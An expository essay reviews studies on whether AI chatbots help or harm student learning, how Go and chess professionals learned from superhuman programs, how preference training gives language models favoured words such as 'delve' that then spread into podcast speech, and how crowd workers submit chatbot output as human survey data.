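Students who can ask a chatbot directly can finish their work more easily. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

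The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. The first group had only textbooks and notes. The second could also use GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, whose prompt contained the correct solutions, the mistakes teachers expected, and an instruction to give hints without the answer. Each program's score below is the textbook group's average plus the program's estimated effect.

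| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores roughly unchanged, so its users avoided the harm but learned no more than students with a textbook. GPT Tutor users still believed that they had done better, and GPT Base users did not notice that they had done worse.

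Users most often asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. On practice problems that it reliably got right, its users did far better than the textbook group. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, the estimates imply that they would have done slightly worse than the textbook group. This pattern helps to show that users were copying the program's answers.

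Students did about equally badly on the exam whether or not GPT Base tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem, and there was only weak evidence that its arithmetic errors mattered. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students did badly mainly because they had missed practice, and that they had not learned the program's mistakes. Vicente and Matute's participants, by contrast, kept making a simulated AI's errors after they stopped receiving its help. They had repeatedly seen the same simple pattern and could learn it as a rule, whereas someone who copies a final answer in algebra may learn no rule.

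The exam came at the end of each session, so the trial measured only an immediate loss. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also report that people who have had a machine's help do worse without it, and add that they give up more easily.

### What the stronger studies find

Many favourable summaries of AI in education are unreliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that pool the results of earlier studies. All 39 had reached a positive conclusion, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

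For the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford accepted only studies that could separate the effect of AI from other causes, usually by assigning people at random. They have accepted 52 papers so far from a collection that had reached 1,686 by the end of June 2026. Most of the collection is preprints, and a language model did part of the screening before researchers read the remaining candidates. AI was more likely to help when students used it to explain material, guide their practice or comment on their own work than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In her Education Week article on the review, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), Schwartz also stresses that almost every promising use came with caveats.

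One trial in the review found both lasting and temporary gains among students who used a chatbot. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, with or without a chatbot. Those with the chatbot scored higher on a knowledge test that day and again a week later, both times without help. Students who mostly used it for explanations also kept more of their improvement in writing, while those who mostly used it to draft text wrote better essays only while they had it. But the students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with.

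Walker and colleagues say that the evidence does not yet show whether gains last longer than a week. The study with the longest delay in their table had a negative result. Barcaui asked 85 Brazilian business students to prepare a presentation and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT did worse, but they had also spent less time preparing (3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others), so the study does not separate the effect of ChatGPT's answers from the effect of studying less.

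Students in ordinary courses seem to take the same shortcut. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million answers from an American mathematics platform. Some of the problems were text that is easy to paste into a chatbot, and others depended on graphs. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when nobody was supervising. In supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about a quarter relative to the graph problems. The graph problems serve as a comparison because other reasons for the students to improve or decline would have applied to both kinds of problem.

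Hints do not always teach better than immediate answers. In another trial in the review, Cao and colleagues gave 199 college students feedback from GPT-5, either an immediate answer with an explanation or encouragement and hints before the answer. The students who got the immediate answer scored higher on the later test. An explained answer can show a method, as a worked example in a textbook does. GPT Base's users, by contrast, often asked only for the result, and half the time they got a wrong one.

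Even a tutor that explains well may take up time without improving learning. In a trial with 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8, Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics program. Pupils with the tutor completed fewer questions and did no better overall on a delayed test. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar result at the University of Nottingham, where Franco and colleagues taught 572 students some Esperanto in a single session. Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than those who could only browse the web, and their exam scores were not reliably different, even when they also had written advice on using ChatGPT to learn.

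Some longer trials are more encouraging. In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classrooms either continued as usual or used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils using it worked in pairs, while their teacher set objectives and led class discussions. Among the 1,423 pupils in the analysis, scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, and stronger pupils gained more. The trial measured the combined effect of teacher, partner and chatbot, because the comparison classes had none of this arrangement.

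A five-month Python course for 770 Taiwanese high-school students tested machine-guided training with the kind of comparison group that Gravity Spy's field experiment lacked. According to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, every student had the same chatbot and materials, and only the order of the practice problems varied. Some students followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard, while others got a sequence that a program adapted to how they were working. The adaptive order raised scores on an exam taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations.

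*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters, mostly in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects. Instructors designed their own tools, such as coaches that asked students to explain their reasoning, or simulated clients to interview. Classes were randomly assigned to start using the tools immediately or wait a term. On exams without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision, the classes that started immediately scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the waiting classes, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. An increase of 0.32 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.

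Li and colleagues attribute the result to the instructors' knowledge of their own students. That is plausible, but the trial only compared classes that used the instructors' tools with classes still waiting for them. A fair test would need a third set of classes using a standard chatbot. Teachers also contributed solutions and common mistakes to GPT Tutor in Turkey, which did not raise exam scores. Students there had only four sessions, while the university students had their tools for a full term, and this difference may matter as much as who designed the tools.

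### Go players after AlphaGo

Nobody designed Go and chess programs as tutors, and the programs do not explain their moves in words. Professionals study them anyway.

The first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of strong human Go players, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules instead of learning from human games, which left it free to play differently from people. It searched ahead for better moves than its neural network first proposed, then trained the network to predict those moves and the winner of the game. AlphaZero applied this method to chess, where older programs had relied heavily on human-written rules for judging a position.

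To see what happened to the people, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. In simplified form,

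Cost of a move = win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move

If the program's choice would give a player a 54% chance of winning and their move gives 51%, their move is 3 percentage points worse. By this kind of measure, professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also more often played moves that had not appeared before, and these became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

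A move counts as novel here if it had not appeared in earlier human games. The first professional to copy an unusual opening from a program would therefore count as original. That player has become less like other people and more like the program, so novelty can rise through imitation alone. The quality measure has a related weakness, because a program judged the moves and anyone who plays like a program will score well. However, a player who finds a different move with an equal chance of winning will score just as well.

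The study also compares earlier years with later ones and has no comparison group of professionals whom the programs could not have influenced, so better training or stronger young players could have contributed to the improvement. A sudden improvement after decades of records makes the programs a likely cause, but it does not show how players used them. Players can memorise a program's opening, but within a few dozen moves a game usually reaches a position that nobody has studied. Good play after that would be better evidence of understanding than good play in the opening, and an average over many moves can hide the difference.

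### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tested understanding more directly, with AlphaZero and four top chess grandmasters. They first searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. Each pattern was a candidate "concept", roughly an unnamed strategic idea.

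The researchers then discarded concepts that people probably knew already or could not learn. They checked for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's internal activity on its own games with its activity on human games. They checked whether a concept could be taught by training a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it, then testing whether this network chose AlphaZero's moves in other positions.

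Four grandmasters tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those positions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new set. Memorised moves would have helped little with new positions, so the improvement suggests that the grandmasters had learned something general.

The evidence is still limited. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice with this unusual kind of puzzle. The correct answer was also defined as whatever AlphaZero chose, so a grandmaster could have learned to predict the program's moves without knowing why they worked. This makes understanding hard to distinguish from skilled imitation. Longer play against strong opponents, who would punish a move made for the wrong reason, would be a harder test.

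### Where the loop stops

In most of these cases, the people who learned did not change the machine that taught them. AlphaZero trained only on games against itself, so it could not learn from anything the four grandmasters discovered. This kept out human errors, but also any good ideas that its own games had not produced.

The Eedi tutors came closer to a loop in which people and machines train each other. They changed 926 of LearnLM's drafts, and each change could serve as training data because it pairs a reply the tutor rejected with one the tutor preferred. The platform logged every change, but the LearnLM Team and Eedi describe using them to audit the drafts and do not mention retraining. In 44% of the changes, the tutor was adjusting the pace, often because a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on while LearnLM kept asking why. Training on these changes would probably make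 LearnLM less tiresome. It could also make the model a worse tutor, by removing some of the questioning that may have helped pupils with the next topic.

In the university trial, instructors relayed some of the feedback from students to the tutor. Four of the 25 instructors Li and colleagues interviewed said they used chat logs to see where students were struggling, and several rewrote their prompts during the term. A student's confusion one week could therefore change the hints classmates received the next, although the underlying language model stayed the same.

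In Go, people and programs could end up training each other without anyone planning it. The first AlphaGo learned from human games. A program that learned the same way from professional games played since 2016 would be learning partly from people who had studied earlier programs.

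## From raters' preferences to everyday speech

Copying is easier to detect in word choice than in Go, where a player may make the same move as a machine simply because it is the best one. Words also let researchers trace an indirect influence from raters to a model, and from the model to the speech of people who have never met those raters. Different teams have tested different steps in this process, and the quality of their evidence varies widely.

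"Delve" is the usual example because its use rose so steeply. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted "delves" 0.21 times per million words in medical abstracts from 2020 and 14.38 times in abstracts from early 2024. They then identified 21 other words, including "intricate", "underscores" and "realm", that had become more common for no obvious reason (unlike "omicron") and that ChatGPT used more often than scientists do. Almost all of them were already becoming more common before ChatGPT's release, so the program may have sped up a trend that scientists had started.

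### Where a model gets its favourite words

Juzek and Ward found little sign that models overuse words because those words were common in their training text. ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words when it wrote abstracts. The word appeared about 3 times per million in abstracts from fields such as physics and mathematics, and less than once per million in news, Wikipedia and medical abstracts. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so they could check only the kinds of text it probably includes.

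Juzek and Ward's next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. The Base version has only learned to predict text, while the Instruct version has also had preference training. Both versions received the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and wrote continuations. The table gives uses per million words for a few of the words that increased most.

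| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Radar" is on the list by accident, because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct version kept to the subject. Most of the other differences look like real habits. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the Base version, and it used 813 of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

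Something Meta did between the two versions therefore changed the vocabulary. Preference training is the most likely cause, but the Instruct version was also trained on example answers, safety and tool use. Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that this other training inflates particular words, though their comparison cannot separate its effects from those of preference training. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which concerns the models' habit of stating something only to correct it, also attributes that habit to preference training, but acknowledges that this is an inference from research on single words.

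A developer can check its own training records, as OpenAI did when its models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The habit started with GPT-5.1 and grew over several model generations, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). According to The Decoder's summary of the findings, *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. This is the clearest evidence that a small flaw in a reward can give a model a favourite word, but it does not show that raters' tastes made models favour "delve".

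### Whether raters prefer these words

Juzek and Ward tested the raters' part of the chain directly. They needed pairs of abstracts with the same content but different amounts of the suspect vocabulary, so they gave each word a score based on how much more often the Instruct version used it:

Score of a word = (Instruct rate − Base rate) / Base rate × 100 / 1,000

An abstract's score is the sum of the points for all its words. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million, an increase of about 2,800%, so each use adds 2.8 points. The Instruct version wrote 500 variants of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers discarded variants of the wrong length and any that contained "delve" or another notorious word, because they expected raters to recognise those words. They then chose 30 pairs of the remaining variants, matched for length, with the largest gaps in score. The high-scoring versions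 averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

The formula gives a lot of weight to words that the Base version rarely used. A single use of "nuanced" is worth 8.3 points, which is more than the average for a high-scoring abstract. That figure depends on only one or two uses in the Base version's 2.3 million words.

The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. About 90% were in Africa and the rest in South-East Asia. Each person saw 20 of the pairs and picked the abstract they preferred in each. They chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

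This small lead was highly significant in the main test, but that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave about 19 of them. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tested whether the preference differed from zero, not from the 50% of an even split. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only one and a half standard errors from an even split, a difference that chance could plausibly produce.

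The 4,039 ratings came from the recruits who remained after the researchers excluded 187 people, or 46.8%: 158 failed the attention checks, 18 answered too fast and 11 rated too few pairs. They report that other online studies have lost similar shares. The exclusions probably did not create the preference, because the site placed the two versions on the left and right at random, and people who click without reading would only pull the result towards 50%. But they may have made the sample less like the workforce it was meant to represent. One of the researchers' theories is that hurried, badly paid raters treat certain words as a sign of quality, but this experiment paid about $15 an hour and removed the people who hurried most.

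People chose the high-scoring version in 46.6% of the comparisons that included "nuanced" and in 54.5% of the rest. The researchers suggest that some people may have recognised "nuanced" as a chatbot's word, but they noticed the pattern only after seeing the results.

A 52.4% preference, even if real, is small compared with the change in the model's word use. In the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.1 points, yet the Instruct version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the Base version. Training can exaggerate a slight preference, as it apparently did with the goblins, but nobody in this study trained a model on the recruits' choices to see whether it would use "nuanced" or "underscore" more often. It is therefore plausible that raters' preferences influenced the model's word use, but the evidence that raters prefer these words is weak.

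### The African English explanation

A popular explanation for "delve" is that ChatGPT picked up the word from its raters' dialect. In April 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that the word is more common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, where companies cheaply hire people to rate chatbots' answers.

Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries, and found no variety of English in which they were especially common. This is weak evidence against the idea, because most of the collections contain only about a million words, and "delve" occurs about twice per million words in ordinary news text. A collection of that size could contain four uses or none by chance, so only a very large difference between countries would be detectable.

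The experiment with mostly African recruits does not settle the matter either, because it had no British or American group for comparison. The most direct test would show the same pairs to raters in several countries. In an earlier experiment with 201 people in India, when one abstract in a pair used "delve" in its opening sentence, where the word was most conspicuous, participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. They had no clear preference in the other pairs. ChatGPT had been instructed to include certain words in those abstracts, which may have made some of them clumsy.

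Models also overuse similar words in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) had a model continue news articles and compared the results with what journalists had written. In English, the model used "emphasize" 5,180 times and the journalists 16 times. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that a verb with roughly that meaning was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. A Nigerian turn of phrase seems an unlikely source for a habit in so many languages, although the Korean study also notes that if most preference data is in English, a model may carry its overused English words into other languages by translating them.

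The raters' age might matter as much as where they live. They tend to be young, and most of the words were already spreading, so their choices may have given the model a younger generation's vocabulary before it became widespread. Or the task itself could explain their preference, if anyone skimming unfamiliar text would favor impressive words. Juzek and Ward leave all of these possibilities open.

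### Words that a tool supplies

The next link is the model's influence on how its users speak. Written text is a poor guide to this, because a scientist whose abstract contains "delves" may have pasted in a paragraph from ChatGPT without internalising the word.

A model can also supply vocabulary when a writer asks for much less. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three recent models to compare their revisions with the students' own.

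They measured the change in vocabulary with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use every word at the same rate and rises as those rates differ more. The students' revisions typically scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, the most restrained of the models, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision, and GPT-5-mini reached nearly three times the students' level. All three models moved the essays in the same direction. Even when asked for minimal edits, they used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and at least 40% more adjectives, so the essays lost much of their first-person voice.

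Sometimes the argument changed too. One student had concluded that America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the student's conclusion, which no longer followed.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they liked. Those who had it write much of the text found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. Their essays were also 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question. They chose to rely on the chatbot, so some may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The comparison of revisions is better evidence, because the students and the models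 started from identical drafts.

None of this shows that the writers themselves changed. A word count could easily mislead someone looking for such a change, because a writer who wants a model only to fix the commas can end up with the model's vocabulary in the text.

### ChatGPT's words in unscripted speech

Unscripted talk largely avoids this problem. The largest study of unscripted talk is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The expanded July 2026 version covers podcasts up to April 2026.

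The researchers began with 1.4 million English-language episodes and kept only conversations between at least two people. To remove scripted ones, they had three listeners rate short clips from 399 episodes by how often the speakers hesitated, repeated themselves or said "um". They trained a classifier on these ratings and used it to sort the rest, with about 90% accuracy. That left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. They transcribed everything with one program because "um" had suddenly become more common in YouTube's own transcripts in 2020, probably because the software changed.

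To find out which words ChatGPT favours, they asked several GPT models to polish texts from before its release and compared the results with the originals. "Delve" came top. They then needed to know how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. They estimated this with a method called synthetic control, which economists developed for policies that affect a single state or country. It builds a stand-in for the affected case out of several unaffected ones:

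1. For each month over six years before the release, count the share of episodes that contain "delve".
2. Find other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. Leave out the closest synonyms, because someone who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less often.
3. Keep the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar course.
4. Give these words weights that add up to 100%, chosen so that the mixture follows "delve" as closely as possible before the release.
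5. Follow the same mixture after the release, and compare it with how often people actually said "delve".

The words in the mixture are unrelated in meaning to "delve", and the most heavily weighted are "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%) and "convey" (16%). If the mixture predicts that 2% of episodes will contain "delve" and 2.88% do, its use is 44% above the expected level.

That was the actual gap in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, with a plausible range of 22% to 63%. To see how often such a gap might arise by chance, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured it. None departed from its own mixture as sharply as "delve" did.

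Other words support the result. Of the 36 that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their mixtures, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly declined. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, the average change was close to zero. The rise of "delve" also stayed the same when they removed the ten shows that used the word most.

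The method still depends on its comparison words. If ChatGPT changed how people use "arc" or "dose", the prediction is off, and Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They also did not follow individual speakers, so they cannot tell whether people who said "delve" had used ChatGPT, read its prose elsewhere or picked up the word from a colleague. And if one episode in ten is misclassified, some scripted episodes remain in the analysis. Hosts who began writing scripts with ChatGPT after 2022 would produce the same pattern without having internalised its vocabulary. Science and technology hosts are probably among the most likely to write scripts this way.

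### A smaller and more cautious study

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) asked the same question in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, but they used far less data and claimed less. They studied 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers from each show before and after 2022. The transcripts totaled 22.1 million words.

Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while 87 of their synonyms rose by only 3%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled. But "crucial" fell by 25% and "realm" by 18%, and the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant.

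The two studies agree about "delve" more than this suggests. Anderson and colleagues found that its use rose by 47%, almost the same as the 44% in the larger study. They had only about 30 uses of the word before 2022 and 50 afterwards, too few to rule out chance. Their later period also ran into 2025, when use of the word was already falling in the larger study.

The two studies' results differ more seriously on "crucial", one of the words that clearly rose in the larger study. Part of the reason may be that Yakura and colleagues measured a change of direction relative to similar words over 18 months, while the smaller study compared plain averages over several years. A word can become less common overall and still be used more than the mixture of similar words predicts. Lex Fridman's podcast also supplied about a fifth of the smaller study's words in the earlier period and almost a third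 in the later one, so a few talkative guests could have moved the averages.

Anderson and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the rise, because they had no estimate of what would have happened without it and many of the words were already spreading. The larger study used synthetic control to make such an estimate, so it is better evidence of a cause. Together, the two studies give fairly good support for an influence on people who talk about science and technology in public. The evidence for everyone else is much weaker. In a sample of podcasts of every other kind, "delve" was only 9% above its expected level, which could be chance, and in sports podcasts it was 7% below. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, write that language models have already joined "the human speech community", which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

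### A cup or a mug

Podcasts cannot show how a chatbot's word gets into someone's speech, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people each played 12 rounds of a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot could see one of six pictures, and the player asked questions by text to work out which. Players did not know that the chatbot had been instructed to use one word from each of nine pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "cup" or "mug", "fix" or "repair", and "shiny" or "glossy". The researchers randomly chose which word of each pair a player would see. After each round, players described the picture aloud.

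They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles, and afterwards described new pictures with no chatbot present.

| Stage | Used the chatbot's word | Used the other word |
|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| After the puzzles, new pictures | 58% | 23% |

In the remaining cases, most people used neither word. The effect hardly faded after the puzzles, and when players later chose between the two words directly, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 players (3%) had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary, so most were evidently not copying it on purpose.

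Because the words each player saw were chosen at random, the experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can change what people say a few minutes later. It is weaker evidence about the spread of "delve", because the players already knew both words in every pair and neither word sounded more learned than the other. In the last stage, just after 12 rounds of using the chatbot's words to identify pictures, players had to describe pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so some may have kept to words that had worked. People pick up words from human partners in much the same way, and without a human partner for comparison, the experiment can't show whether people are more likely to keep using a chatbot's words. Testing players a week later, in a conversation about something else, would give better evidence of lasting habits.

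### Why "delve" fell again

Use of "delve" in the podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then declined. The table shows how far its use was above or below the expected level, with the plausible range in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
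| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Sample of other categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

"Delve" was below its predicted level in every row, but the range excludes zero only in the last one. The figures are good evidence that the rise is over, and weaker evidence that people now say "delve" less than they would have if ChatGPT had never existed. The predictions also become less reliable with time, because the use of "arc" and "dose" could have changed for unrelated reasons over more than three years.

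Scientists are also writing "delve" less often. Anderson and colleagues found that use of the word in its various forms fell from about 22 per million words of medical abstracts in 2024 to about 15 in the first quarter of 2025.

One explanation is that people began to avoid "delve" once it had a reputation as a chatbot's word, much as some writers now avoid the em dash. That would be differentiation following a period of imitation. The other explanation is that developers changed their models, so people met the word less often and the habit faded. Developers can influence which words a model uses. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it instructed the model in its coding app Codex never to mention goblins, gremlins or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

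Newer GPT models add "delve" less often than older ones did. Yakura and colleagues divided the odds that an abstract contained the word after a model polished it by the odds before. The ratio was about 380 for GPT-3.5, 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 for GPT-4o. For GPT-5 it was 0.7, which means that model removes the word more often than it adds it.

The timing does not show which explanation is right, because OpenAI made GPT-4o free in May 2024, just as jokes and articles about "delve" were spreading. Several details favour avoidance, but none is conclusive. GPT-4o still heavily overused "delve" when the decline began. Less exposure should also let a word return to its old level, but would not obviously push it lower. GPT-5 might have pushed it lower if people also imitate what a model leaves out, but the words that ChatGPT used less than people do showed no matching decline in the podcasts.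 And "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels. "Boast" never became a joke as "delve" did, and Juzek and Ward found that "boasts" had almost vanished from the abstracts of GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, so a model can apparently drop a word without speakers doing the same.

A better test would separate a word's reputation from its frequency in models' output. If speakers drop words because they have become notorious, they should use a notorious word less even while models keep using it, and should keep using a word that developers quietly remove from models' output. If exposure is the cause, they should keep using the notorious word and use the removed one less. Many words are candidates for the first case. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and found "flickered" among the most overused words of nearly all of them. If "flickered"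 spreads in speech and then becomes a joke while models keep using it, researchers could check whether speakers use it less.

An experiment could show sooner whether people pick up a model's words or avoid those they associate with AI. Researchers could have people chat with a model that says "delve" often or never, tell half of each group that the word is typical of AI, and record their conversations over the following weeks. If the people who were told used the word less, whichever model they had talked to, they would be avoiding it. If only the model made a difference, developers would have more control over everyday vocabulary than speakers do.

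## When machine output returns as human data

Chatbot output can enter human data without changing how anyone speaks. For example, an annotator might paste a task into a chatbot and submit the reply, which the project then records as a person's judgement. A developer who trains a model on the project's data is then training it on an earlier model's output, probably without knowing.

### The first estimates

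*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated how often crowd workers submitted machine-written text about six months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers offered workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words, and analysed 46 summaries from 44 people. The task came from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people retell it, so the researchers had summaries written before ChatGPT. They trained a classifier to distinguish these from summaries ChatGPT wrote. The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human.

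The sample was tiny, and summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the estimate is a poor guide to tasks such as labelling photographs. But the same team found a similar rate a month later among 168 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for academic studies. The team then randomly gave 720 people one of nine versions of the task (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). Estimated chatbot use was 27.6% with no restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when the instructions directly asked people not to use a chatbot and the abstract appeared as an image, so they could not copy its text.

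The summaries the classifier flagged were much more alike than the others, but they kept more of the abstract's essential keywords (40% against 31%). A client who only wants good summaries might prefer them, but they are useless for studying how people summarise, which was the purpose of the original task.

### One survey on two platforms

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for chatbot use in an ordinary survey. In July and August 2025 they asked 250 Americans multiple-choice and written questions about drones and privacy. The web page recorded typing, copying and pasting, as the consent form explained.

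The researchers flagged anyone who admitted using a chatbot, anyone who pasted something for every written question, and anyone who both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. These rules miss people who retyped a chatbot's answer and may flag people who drafted their answers in another program, so the figures below are rates of suspected chatbot use.

| Platform and version | People | Suspected of using a chatbot |
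|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request to avoid AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

On the same five-minute survey, Xu and Malkin flagged four people on Prolific and 41 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%) for suspected chatbot use. With about 50 people in each group, the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. Some of these accounts may have belonged to a coordinated group, so the 83.7% may be better read as a share of accounts than of independent people. All participants on both platforms had approval rates above 98%, so a high approval rate evidently did little to screen out chatbot use.

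The countermeasures had mixed results. Asking people on Prolific to avoid AI coincided with a fall from four suspected users to none, too small a change to rule out chance. Disabling copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk apparently reduced chatbot use, although the researchers had to identify it by hand because their usual evidence was missing. But 29.4% of the responses were now of very low quality, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about combining personal data. Another 13.7% had no typing record, which suggests those participants tampered with the page. Xu and Malkin advise against disabling pasting because data quality fell, although they acknowledge that the poor answers may have more to do with Mechanical Turk than with the restriction. The best evidence that prevention works is still the 2023 experiment, in which a direct request and an obstacle together cut use by almost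 half.

Of the suspected chatbot users, 67% correctly answered a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood the survey, compared with 91% of the other participants. Current chatbots answer that question easily, so these people may have used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves. Their written answers covered more themes but resembled one another more closely. Only 11% of their answers asked for drone operators to delete personal data, compared with 30% of other participants' answers. A researcher who pooled all the answers could underestimate how many people want their data deleted. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users in this comparison were on Mechanical Turk, so some of the differences may come from the platform rather than the chatbot.

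Prolific's 8% is the suspected use that Xu and Malkin counted in one survey. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants, also on Prolific, reported using language models for written survey questions, but they were describing their habits across many surveys.

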